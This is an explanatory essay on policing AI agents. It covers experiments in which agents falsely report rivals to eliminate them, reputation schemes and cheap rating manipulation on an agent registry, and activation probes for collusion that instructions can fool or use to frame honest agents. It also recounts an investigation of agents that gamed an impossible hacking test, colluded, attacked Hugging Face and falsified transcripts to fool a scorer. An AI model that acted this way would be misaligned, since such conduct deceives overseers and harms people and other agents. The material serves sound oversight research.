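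Some of the bad agents were models fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of bad advice and insecure computer code that had nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reporting. In those runs, Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned the good agents on good advice and secure code, so that extra training alone could not explain any difference. In other runs, the bad agents were ordinary models with hostile instructions. The mildest instructions were to win at all costs. A second version hinted that the agents could use the rules to eliminate competitors, and a third explicitly told them to file reports for that purpose.

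After each run, a language model read what every agent had written and done and judged whether that agent had broken a rule. The model agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents. Most of its errors were missed violations, so some reports that the experiment counted as false were probably true.

### False reports that nobody taught

Ye and Steinhardt first tried the simplest policy, which removed any agent that another agent reported. As expected, the fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. In the marketing and chatbot environments, a much larger share of the bad agents' reports was false than of the good agents' reports. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few threatened rivals in private messages or asked other agents to file reports for them.

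Nobody had trained these agents to make false reports. Earlier research had found that models trained on a narrow kind of harmful material may misbehave in unrelated tasks, and here the misbehaviour extended to the reporting system meant to police it. The result held for a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. Doubling the training examples from 10,000 to 20,000 increased the number of false reports, but adding more competitors did not noticeably change the rate. In both environments, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones.

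At the lake, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because the agents' interests differed. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. An agent that overfishes takes from everybody's future catch, so even a selfish agent has good reason to report the real offenders. Instant removal therefore worked more or less as intended.

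The number of offenders there were to report probably doesn't explain the difference between the fishing agents and the chatbots. In the transcripts that Ye and Steinhardt used to check their judge, it flagged 55% of the fishing agents and 56% of the chatbots, so random accusations would have been right about equally often in both settings. (In marketing it flagged only 31%.) It is harder to rule out that offenders were easier to spot at the lake, where every agent saw how many fish the others had caught. A large catch is easier to recognise than a misleading answer.

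Agents with hostile instructions that told them only to win at all costs filed modestly more false reports than good agents in the marketing and chatbot environments. They matched the fine-tuned agents there only when given the hint about eliminating competitors. At the lake, they filed far more false reports than the fine-tuned agents, and most of the agents were gone within three rounds. Their instructions described the environment as a zero-sum contest, in which one agent's gain is always another's loss. This was untrue of the lake and may have misled them.

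### Five ways of handling a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five policies, which they call mechanisms. Naive is the instant removal already described. Checked adds a verifier, a small language model that reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason, then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Only a score of 1 leads to removal. A bad agent whose report fails can try again next round without penalty.

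Backfire adds a penalty: if the verifier rejects a report, the platform removes the reporter.

RepVote instead gives each agent a reputation as a reporter. If the verifier has upheld v of its reports and rejected f, its reputation is

r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A newcomer therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. When that score reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the accused, the reporters' reputations change according to the result, and the suspicion score returns to zero. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, but a report from an agent with a lower reputation needs support from other reports.

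EscRepVote makes each rejected report cost more than the last:

r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

with k set to 3 in the main experiment.

If a newcomer's first two reports are both false, RepVote lowers its reputation from 2/3 to 2/5. Under EscRepVote, the two reports add 3 and then 6 to the denominator, so the reputation falls to 2/12, or 1/6. Two reports of weight 2/5 would still trigger a check, but it would take four of weight 1/6. To get back to 2/3, the agent would need four accurate reports under RepVote and 18 under EscRepVote.

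The escalating penalty is meant to stop an agent from building up its reputation with true reports and then using it to offset false ones. Under RepVote, an agent could make 100 false reports out of 300 and still finish with a newcomer's reputation. If each false report simply counted three times, it could make 42. Under EscRepVote, it could make only nine.

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of rule-breakers removed (recall) and the share of compliant agents removed (the false-positive rate) from round to round. They plotted recall against the false-positive rate and divided the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher scores are better. The table gives the scores for fine-tuned bad agents and for those explicitly instructed to abuse reporting.

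| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishing, told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
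| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

The full comparison has twelve settings, including the two milder sets of hostile instructions. EscRepVote came first or second in eleven of them, and its worst score was 1.77. In eight of the twelve, it also needed less verifier work than Checked, because reports from discredited agents no longer triggered checks. Backfire had the highest scores against agents that openly abused reporting, but it scored 0.72 among the fine-tuned chatbots, the worst result in the comparison.

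Small differences in these scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with four seeds instead of eight, its score for fine-tuned marketing agents was 3.40 rather than 2.76.

### The cost to honest reporters

Backfire does well when bad agents constantly file false reports, because those reports soon get them removed. But it also removes good agents that make a mistake. When agents in the marketing environment were told only to win, Backfire had removed about as many rule-breakers as EscRepVote by the last round, but it had also removed roughly twice the share of compliant agents.

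An honest and correct report can still fail because the verifier could be wrong. It was a very small model, chosen because it was cheap to run. It could also give a borderline case 0.5, which did not count as valid. If the verifier rejects one honest report in ten, an agent that files ten honest reports has a 65% chance of being removed under Backfire, while an agent that never reports anyone avoids this risk. Backfire therefore tends to remove the honest agents that report most, which benefits rule-breakers.

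The Socialist Revolutionaries did something similar when they tried Vladimir Burtsev for slandering Azef. If Lopukhin had refused to talk on the train, Burtsev would probably have lost, even though he was honest and right. Other members who doubted Azef would then have had good reason to keep quiet.

The experiment probably did not measure this kind of fear. The agents' instructions warned that a report could get its target banned but did not mention any danger to the reporter. Agents that understood the risk might have reported less, and the risk could have deterred honest reporters as well as liars.

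EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report, but its penalties never expire, which would be a problem in a system that ran for more than 15 rounds. An honest agent with 5% of its reports rejected would have a reputation of 0.68 after 100 reports, about where it started, but 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. The platform would then largely ignore an agent that is right 95% of the time. The operator could let penalties for old errors expire, but that would also help a dishonest agent that is willing to wait between false reports.

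### What the verifier could see

The bad agents lied about what others had done but did not plant evidence. The verifier read the real posts, answers and catches, so it could clear an innocent agent by checking that agent's record. William Albertson had no such record to point to when the FBI's forged report turned up.

Under the reputation formulas, an agent could raise its reputation by forging records. If it planted evidence against two innocent agents and the verifier upheld both reports, its reputation would rise from 2/3 to 0.8. The closest thing to forgery in the experiment was a handful of private messages in which chatbots tried to trick an opponent into giving a bad or prohibited answer. This was entrapment rather than forgery, because a verifier that read the answer would have found a real violation.

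An agent can also build a good reputation honestly and then abuse it. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in groups of agents that debate a problem and then vote, with more weight given to agents that have done well before. In one example, three malicious agents with excellent records could outvote seven honest ones on a geometry question. The paper's system also judges the quality of each current answer and limits the combined weight of copies of the same model. On a set of mathematics problems, it was right 62% of the time under attack, compared with 54% for the best alternative.

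RepVote and EscRepVote are less exposed to this problem because a good reputation only gets a report checked, and the verifier still has to find a violation.

### Reports that nobody can check

In many organisations, a boss has only an employee's word that a supervisor is stealing or harassing people. Chassang and Padró i Miquel model this situation in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) with a principal who can intervene, an agent who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who knows whether the agent is misbehaving and can report it. The agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

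If the principal intervenes whenever the monitor reports something and never otherwise, the agent can infer from any intervention that the monitor reported it. If the agent's threat keeps the monitor silent, the principal doesn't intervene, and the agent never has to carry out the threat. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too readily to reports will stop receiving them.

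They recommend blurring the connection between reports and interventions. The principal should sometimes intervene without a report and sometimes do nothing after one. For example, the principal might intervene after 60% of reports and also 20% of the time when there has been no report. If the agent initially thought there was a 10% chance of a report, an intervention would raise that to only 25%. If the principal intervened after every report and never otherwise, an intervention would make the agent certain. The threat also becomes harder to sustain, because when the monitor has said nothing, the agent must still retaliate 20% of the time or be exposed as bluffing. For the monitor, reporting raises the chance of retaliation from 20% to 60%, instead of from zero to certainty.

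In the same way, regular random house searches by the police would have made it safer to rescue prisoners on information from Stakeknife.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested the idea with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed workers by phone about harassment and, for some workers, had a computer record a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. Anyone whose answer appeared as a complaint could blame the computer. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the trial randomly assigned 2,245 workers to nine groups that received different combinations of survey techniques.

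Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from 1.5% of workers to about 6%. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271%, from 1.8% to nearly 7%, and reports of threatening behaviour by 45%, from 9.9% to about 14%. These figures exclude the automatic complaints, which the researchers can easily subtract because they choose the rate. If the computer turns 20% of "no" answers into complaints and 25% of all answers are recorded as complaints, then about 6% of workers really complained.

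The increase is good evidence that fear had kept people quiet, though deniability also protects workers who invent complaints. The survey could measure how common harassment was without establishing whether any one complaint was true. But a platform that removed agents because of randomly added complaints would punish innocent ones by design. It could still inspect agents at random, and an inspected agent would then learn little about whether a colleague had reported it.

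Retaliation would work differently among AI agents. An agent cannot take revenge once the platform has removed it, but its allies or another copy of it might. The agents in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment saw a list of banned agents but not who had reported them, which gave reporters some protection.

Waiting for several people to make the same accusation can fail as a safeguard too. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a powerful person who may abuse several others and faces severe punishment if convicted. That person has reason to limit the number of victims. Each victim then has less reason to expect that others will come forward, and a lone accuser risks retaliation without getting a conviction. Many victims stay silent, while some people who were never harmed may report out of a grudge. In the model, reports can become almost worthless as evidence,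 and abuse is common.

They propose lighter punishment as one remedy. Their *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) reaches a similar result for courts that add up several accusations to decide whether a defendant committed at least one unspecified offence. On an AI platform, a lighter punishment might be to suspend an agent or limit what it can do. Ye and Steinhardt also suggest trying such penalties, partly because mistakes would do less damage. But economic models like these assume that people calculate their interests, and language models often don't. The fine-tuned agents at the lake seemed to calculate theirs, while the agents told to win at all costs helped remove competitors whether or not that made sense.

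### The price of a reputation

AI agents already have public reputations outside the laboratory. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so that agents from different companies can look each other up before doing business. It started on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 13 May, more than 170,000 agents had registered across three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) and had received over 150,000 ratings.

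Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner or operator, who can evade this rule by opening another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they have dealt with the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, came with no proof of payment or link to a completed task.

The registry can report an agent's average rating, and it places almost no limit on the size of a rating. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating will move the average to any target t if its value is

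(n + 1) × t − n × m.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would help only a little. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent would still need only one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. The median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. Damaging a good reputation is also cheap. Under the same limit, 171 ratings of zero would pull the most-rated agent's average below 90, at a cost of about 46 cents on Base.

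For comparison, the median agent on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents. That is 259 times the cost of one rating there, though still too little to justify much effort. The standard's designers also warn against using the plain average and expect users to choose which reviewers to trust. However, the services meant to help them choose did not yet exist in any general form.

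Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who had first put money into each reviewer's account. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base because their accounts traced back to a shared funder. Without the flagged ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings left. A shared funder does not prove collusion, since strangers may have used the same service to set up their accounts. But in the largest groups, reviewers also went through long lists of agents, giving them the same scores with the same labels, which looks automated.

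Most of this was probably meant to make agents look established, and the researchers did not show that anyone had lost money. On BNB Smart Chain, though, the flagged ratings lowered the averages of agents that also had other ratings by a median of 9.1 points. This may not have been deliberate, since most ratings there were between 70 and 80, and a routine 75 lowers the average of an agent that others rate at 90.

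Cheap accounts would also undermine EscRepVote. Ye and Steinhardt's agents kept the same identity throughout, so a liar whose reputation had fallen to 1/6 could not escape it. In an open registry, the liar could create a new account for a few cents and start again at 2/3. The operator could give newcomers a lower starting reputation, but honest newcomers would then struggle to get their reports checked.

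Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, capping the influence of each reviewer and of each group with a common funder, and requiring proof that the reviewer did business with the agent. They also suggest that reviewers pay a deposit, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed their rating. The deposit would make mass lying expensive, but, like Backfire, it would penalise honest reviewers who lost a dispute.

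## Collusion detectors that flag agents who refused to collude

The reporting systems that Ye and Steinhardt tested rely on agents that may lie about one another. An activation probe needs no reports because it uses the suspect agent's internal activations as evidence. In 2026, one group found that probes could identify colluding agents almost perfectly. Another group then found that probes of this kind also flagged agents that had been told to collude and refused.

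### How a probe works

A model's activations take the form of long lists of numbers. To build a collusion probe, researchers use a standard statistical method, logistic regression, to find the weights that best separate the lists of known colluders from those of honest agents. For a new agent, the probe computes

s = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …,

where the z's are the agent's activations, rescaled to a common range, and the d's are the weights. A high score means that the agent resembles the colluders in the training data. The method will use any difference between the two groups, whether or not it has anything to do with colluding.

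*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a set of tests for such probes. In its core task, four agents form a committee and vote between two options. One committee must decide which of two patients gets a liver. Two members learn that the hospital's largest donor favours the patient with the weaker medical case, and they have instructions to argue for that patient without mentioning the donor. They plan in a private channel before the public debate and vote.

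The researchers then combine the four agents' scores into a single group score. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which suits a committee with exactly two colluders.

On the core task, the best method reached an AUROC of 1.00 with each of four open models. Rose and colleagues then tested the probes, without retraining, on a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and signals to a partner through ordinary table talk. The best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00. On six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news stories, the best averages ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. But a method with a good AUROC can still miss most collusion when few false alarms are allowed. With one of the better models, the best method caught only 38% of the colluding groups on these tasks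 when limited to flagging 1% of the honest ones.

LLM judges performed poorly on the blackjack game. One judge, Claude Sonnet 5, marked every run as collusion. When the researchers told it about the card-counting threat, it caught 19 of 20 colluding games but still flagged 9 of 20 honest ones. It made no mistakes when given examples of similar card counting. When given examples from the committee task instead, which were closer to the probes' training data, it caught 11 of 20 colluding games and flagged no honest ones.

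In 14 of the 50 core scenarios, the agents did not clearly collude as instructed, and Rose and colleagues dropped those runs to make sure the rest were really collusive. The remaining training data therefore included no honest agents who had been told to collude, so a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting the instruction.

To check for accidental differences in the data, Rose and colleagues trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it scored near chance. But none of these agents had received the instruction, so the check could not show whether the main probe was detecting it.

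### Agents that decline

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added the missing cases. They reused the committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, and gave a secret instruction to anywhere from one member to all but one. They also created a code-review task in which a board decides whether to approve a software change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check, and the colluders want it approved. Most agents ran on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model.

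Some agents, called decliners, received the colluders' instruction and invitation to the private channel word for word, along with a note saying that they had decided not to take part. Of their 706 private replies, 681 were refusals. Other agents received a private channel for an honest purpose. The chair worried that the committee would rush its decision and had asked a few members to compare notes.

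A probe that followed Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish agents that colluded from agents that declined to. Its AUROC was 0.46, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Mohsin and Rahman also tested AcMAS, a detector published by Xu and colleagues that flags agents whose activations differ too much from those behind normal messages. Its code isn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman wrote their own version. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of agents that were instructed to collude but declined, 76% of agents that had coordinated honestly in private, and 19% of agents with no special instruction. A colluder was therefore about 4.6 times as likely to be flagged as an agent with no special instruction, but only 1.04 times as likely as one that declined, so a flag is almost worthless for telling whether an agent instructed to collude agreed to do it.

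A detector can score well at telling colluders from ordinary agents without looking inside the model. A formula that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size reached an AUROC of 0.88 on that task, but 0.54 at telling colluders from agents who declined to collude.

To keep the probe from flagging decliners, Mohsin and Rahman included them among the honest examples in training, along with other agents that resembled colluders. The resulting probe separated colluders from decliners perfectly, but it might have done so by detecting the note about declining. To find out, they removed the instruction and the private conversation from the agents' context and scored the same public messages again.

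| Task and model | AUROC with the instruction | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, Qwen3-14B | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Code review, Qwen3-14B | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Committee, Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Committee, Mistral-Small-24B | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Most of the probe's success on the main task therefore depended on the instruction and the note. The drop was smaller in the other three settings, where the public messages must have contained more evidence of collusion. The test itself may also have caused part of the drop, because the probe was never trained on a colluder's message without the instruction.

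Another comparison avoids this problem by leaving the instruction to collude in place. In about 15% of the collusion runs, the instructed agents made no private deal and did not vote for the colluders' option. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest groups, the best probe flagged 59% of these inactive groups and 90% of the groups that acted on the instruction. A flag was only about one and a half times as likely when the instructed agents had acted.

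### Scoring before the vote

NARCBench's core task makes detection easier in another way, because it scores each run after the vote. Successful collusion always leaves votes for the colluders' option, and honest committees rarely choose it. Mohsin and Rahman showed that a rule that only checked whether anyone in a group had voted for that option had an AUROC of 0.990, though it could detect nothing before the vote.

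Two LLM judges that read the public conversation each scored 0.97 when tested after the vote and 0.67 when tested before it. The test after the vote included only successful collusion, while the test before it included all 1,000 attempts, of which 588 failed. An operator would want to know about the failed attempts too, and would prefer a warning in time to stop the vote.

The judges had little evidence to use, since in 57% of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote. To estimate how much any reader could learn from the agents' arguments, Mohsin and Rahman had a model label which option each message supported. Three people checked 60 of the messages, and their majority agreed with the model on 97%. When allowed to flag 1% of honest groups, a classifier that used every agent's position in every round caught 5% of attempts, while the best probe caught 86%.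 The classifier's misses were often less serious, though, since only 19% of successful attempts had no colluder publicly arguing for the chosen option.

A committee member wrongly flagged by a probe would have trouble clearing itself with a blameless public record, because most of the colluders had one too, at least until they voted. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiment, by contrast, a verifier could read an agent's posts or count its fish and find that it had broken no rule.

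### Evidence of a real decision

The probes did detect more than the instruction. In 900 further runs, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction but told them they could decide whether to follow it. By a loose count, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. Because all of them had the same prompt, a probe could not learn to separate joiners from refusers by detecting the instruction.

This free-choice probe separated clear joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out scenarios. It also separated the original colluders from decliners at 0.93, although its training data did not include the note about declining. Without the instruction in context, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the best other probe. This suggests that the activations contain some trace of the agent's decision.

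The detector still missed most collusion attempts on the committee task. When allowed to flag 1% of honest groups, it caught 19% of attempts, or 45% after the researchers added more kinds of honest agents to its training data. Adding more examples of agents who joined the collusion barely helped. The small model or the choice of honest examples may have limited the detector, so a larger model might do better.

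In a further test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into the model itself. They fine-tuned one copy on colluders' replies, with the secret instruction deleted, and another on replies from agents that had coordinated honestly. The prompts they then used did not mention collusion. Agents running on the first copy voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, and those on the second never did.

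The best probe separated the two kinds of agent with an AUROC of 0.995, and the free-choice probe with 0.93. Both also did well on messages the agents wrote before any of them had publicly argued for the option. But the best probe's usual threshold no longer worked, because it flagged 21% of the groups running on the honest copy and 28% of those on the original model, as well as every group with a hidden goal. The free-choice probe flagged no honest groups, but only 14% of the groups with a hidden goal.

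These results are evidence against the idea that probes detect only instructions. They don't establish that the probes detected a goal, because fine-tuning on colluders' replies could have left some other trace, such as a particular tone. The test also covered only ten scenarios.

Mohsin and Rahman also erased the pattern that the probe detects from colluders' activations, and collusion then succeeded 26% of the time instead of 41%. Erasing a random pattern had no such effect. Adding the probe's pattern to decliners' activations did not make them collude at any strength the researchers tried. Mohsin and Rahman interpret these results to mean that the probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent holds and has not refused, wherever the goal came from. They say they have not tested this interpretation directly.

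### Being approached is not guilt

Mohsin and Rahman did not test deliberate framing and draw no conclusion about it, but their results suggest it is a danger. If a detector responds to an instruction to collude, anyone who can send one to an honest agent can make that agent look guilty, even if it refuses. With the AcMAS-style detector, receiving and refusing the instruction raised an honest agent's chance of being flagged from 19% to 85%.

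The FBI's interviews with Panthers in Indianapolis had a similar effect, apparently because the party took contact with the Bureau as a sign of betrayal.

The better probe would also be vulnerable. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 committees, of which 10 contain active colluders. At the rates above, the probe flags 9 of those and about 10 honest ones, so a flagged committee has a 48% chance of being guilty. An enemy then sends the instruction to members of 50 honest committees, who ignore it. If the probe flags 59% of these, as it did the inactive groups, the number of flagged committees rises from about 19 to 48, and the chance that a flagged committee is guilty falls to 19%.

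Agents that clearly refuse may be less likely to be wrongly flagged than agents that say nothing. The best probe flagged only 5% of the runs with decliners, and at that rate the chance of guilt in the example would fall only to 43%. But the decliners had a note of their decision in their context, which a real agent would have only if it wrote one itself. Without such a note, the agents that freely refused still scored about two standard deviations above a normal message on the best probe.

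Even if the detector flags only 5% of the runs with decliners, its overall false-positive rate is misleading. Mohsin and Rahman's main test had 1,900 honest runs, so an overall rate of 1% allows 19 false alarms, and about 15 of them would come from the 300 runs with decliners. An operator who measures the rate on agents that nobody has approached will get a much lower figure, and an enemy can raise the true rate by approaching more agents.

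It is unclear how well this would carry over to a real attack, because the experiment put the instruction in the system prompt, where an operator normally gives an agent its orders. An outsider's message would more likely arrive in an email or a web page, and a model might process it differently. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Kale and Vishwanath on probes for prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material that a model reads. Those probes mainly detected that an injection was present. Outside messages can therefore affect a model's activations, but collusion probes may react to them less strongly than injection probes do.

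A probe that detects instructions is still useful if the operator treats its alarm as a sign that something has reached the agent. Mohsin and Rahman make a similar point about agents that someone has hacked or secretly instructed. In a live version of their test, the alarm caught 93% of attempts with a false-positive rate of 0.8%, and it usually went off in the round when the instruction arrived. An investigator could check what the agent had just read and, if the logs are signed, find out who sent it.

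An AI operator could also ask agents to report any invitation to collude. Poland's Workers' Defence Committee did something similar when it asked anyone who had agreed to become an informer to tell the others. A report would give the operator a message to trace, but it would not prove the agent innocent, since a colluder could report an invitation too.

### Collusion and honest coordination

Even a probe that could tell exactly what an agent had decided would not show whether the decision was wrong. The free-choice probe's worst false alarms came from agents that had talked in private for an honest reason. Mohsin and Rahman concluded that the probe detected private agreement more than secret intent. Private agreement can be innocent, as when people organise a surprise party or doctors discuss a case before a meeting.

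Rose and colleagues define a group as colluding if its members have communicated, even indirectly, and all of them then take a harmful action. The system's operator or another outside party decides what counts as harmful. The definition leaves out intent because it is unclear whether language models have consistent aims. Ideally, it would also require that the communication caused the harmful action, but investigators often cannot test this, so Rose and colleagues require only a correlation. Under this looser definition, two agents that talk to each other and then make the same honest mistake have colluded.

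In one experiment by Rose and colleagues, based on a set-up by Shi and colleagues, two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a bug kept them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion, but an LLM judge found collusive reasoning in the agents' explanations in only two of those rounds. The agents may have been covering for each other or just careless, and Rose and colleagues say that more analysis is needed to tell. Three of their five detection methods did no better than chance on this task, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73.

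Mohsin and Rahman's probe also scored at chance, 0.50, on episodes that Shi and colleagues released. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89, because the agents in those episodes colluded openly. It is therefore still unclear whether probes can detect collusion that nobody ordered.

Nakamura and colleagues ran into the same problem when they gave two agents a secret channel. They measured each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. A pair had an advantage if its average regret was lower than the other agents' average. For 11 of 19 models, this advantage grew when the pair had a secret channel but no instruction to collude.

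That count is weak evidence on its own. If the channel made no difference and each model was as likely to gain as to lose, 11 or more of the 19 would gain about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, 15 of the 19 gained, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But even a real gain might not mean collusion. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra place to talk. An extra channel might help a pair simply by letting them plan more carefully.

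By contrast, when agents were not told to collude, the suspicion score from the LLM judge that read their messages rose by at least one point on a five-point scale for only two of the 19 models. Models with higher scores, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to write more and be more willing to coordinate, while the score of the terser Gemini 2.5 Flash did not change. An operator who relied on such a judge might penalise agents for being talkative and cooperative.

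Agents can also act alike without communicating. Idowu and colleagues point out that shared training data, similar designs or the same surroundings can produce patterns that look like coordination. Five copies of one model may all choose the same supplier without having agreed to do so. An operator needs to know how honest agents behave in the same job to recognise a suspicious pattern, and that baseline may not exist for new uses of AI. Idowu and colleagues also warn that harsh penalties for coordination could make agents too cautious to cooperate on useful work.

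They suggest matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal would bring closer scrutiny, an audit might lead to limits on communication, and only strong evidence would lead to sanctions. An audit could replay the episode under changed conditions, such as with some of the agents' messages to each other removed, to see whether the coordination persists.

Replaying an episode could also help an agent that someone had tried to frame. The operator would remove the suspicious instruction and run the agent several times. If it still voted the same way, the instruction probably had not changed its vote. This is close to the causal test that Rose and colleagues left out of their working definition but say they could run on their committee task. Replaying would not help with a goal trained into the weights, because there would be no instruction to remove.

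## Investigations in which AI examined the conduct of other AI

Unlike laboratory researchers, who tell certain agents to collude when they test a detector, people who investigate a real incident don't know in advance which agents, if any, colluded. They may also have far too much material to read. Three outside researchers faced both problems in July and August 2026, when they went to OpenAI's offices to study the attack on Hugging Face. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They used AI to do most of the reading.

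### The records of the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face to a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw, but many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another and set up a message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

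The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the entries were fragments of about 6,000 files that agents had shared, and the rest included about 63,000 messages.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process. If the average transcript was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and 65 working years to read them all.

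METR therefore used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse the transcripts. Copies of the model, often directing further copies, searched for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. They picked out passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free use of the model. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, supplied the records and could remove confidential information from the report. METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

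### An analyst that was also a suspect

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents ran on it, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had since shut down. Like the IRA when Stakeknife worked in its security unit, METR could not be sure whose side its investigator was on. It warned that its methods offered no protection if the analysts were lying, and that reading about so much collusion might have made them more inclined to collude. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have caught them.

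It did catch ordinary mistakes. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of data.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analyst review the case, and that analyst suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR saw no sign that either analyst was deliberately protecting the agent.

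METR worried that this bias made the agents look more honest, impressive and well coordinated than they were. An analyst that believes what it reads will tend to excuse guilty agents, but it could also accuse an innocent one if the transcript contained another agent's false account.

### How METR checked the findings

The researchers read many of the passages that the analysts had picked out, along with some chosen at random. This was slow, because messages often made little sense without their context and the analysts had written well over a thousand pages. METR had to take much of the analysts' work on trust.

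On its second visit, METR could test more rigorously whether it had the right records. It had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR took 100 random messages from the message board and had an analyst search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then supplied a much larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

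In the full set, an analyst found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the probable author of six more. METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. If the true share were only 95%, a sample with at least 99 matches would occur about 4% of the time, so the conclusion is reasonable as long as the matches were correct. The analyst could have invented some of them, but a match points to a particular place in a transcript, so a person can check it much more easily than a summary of an agent's motives.

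Even a complete set of transcripts could mislead, because agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of them, about 7%. The agents did this to appear to have solved their tasks properly, on the mistaken assumption that an automatic scorer would read the transcripts. METR's first search for deception missed the falsified entries. A later search aimed at tampering found the 96 transcripts but missed at least one case METR already knew about. All the falsified entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, though it could not rule out subtler ones.

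A search for agents that had tried to warn a human produced ten hits, only three to six of them genuine. In those, an agent briefly considered raising the alarm and then did nothing. According to the analyst, some agents thought raising the alarm was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Ye and Steinhardt's agents had readily reported one another, but their platform invited reports and an agent could gain from a rival's removal.

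In an experiment at Anthropic with three saboteur models, the company's automated auditor identified only one. A person found the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had received the highest scores for worrying behaviour. The scores were therefore useful for deciding what to read, even though the auditor had drawn the wrong conclusions from the same material.

### What a 5% false-positive rate means

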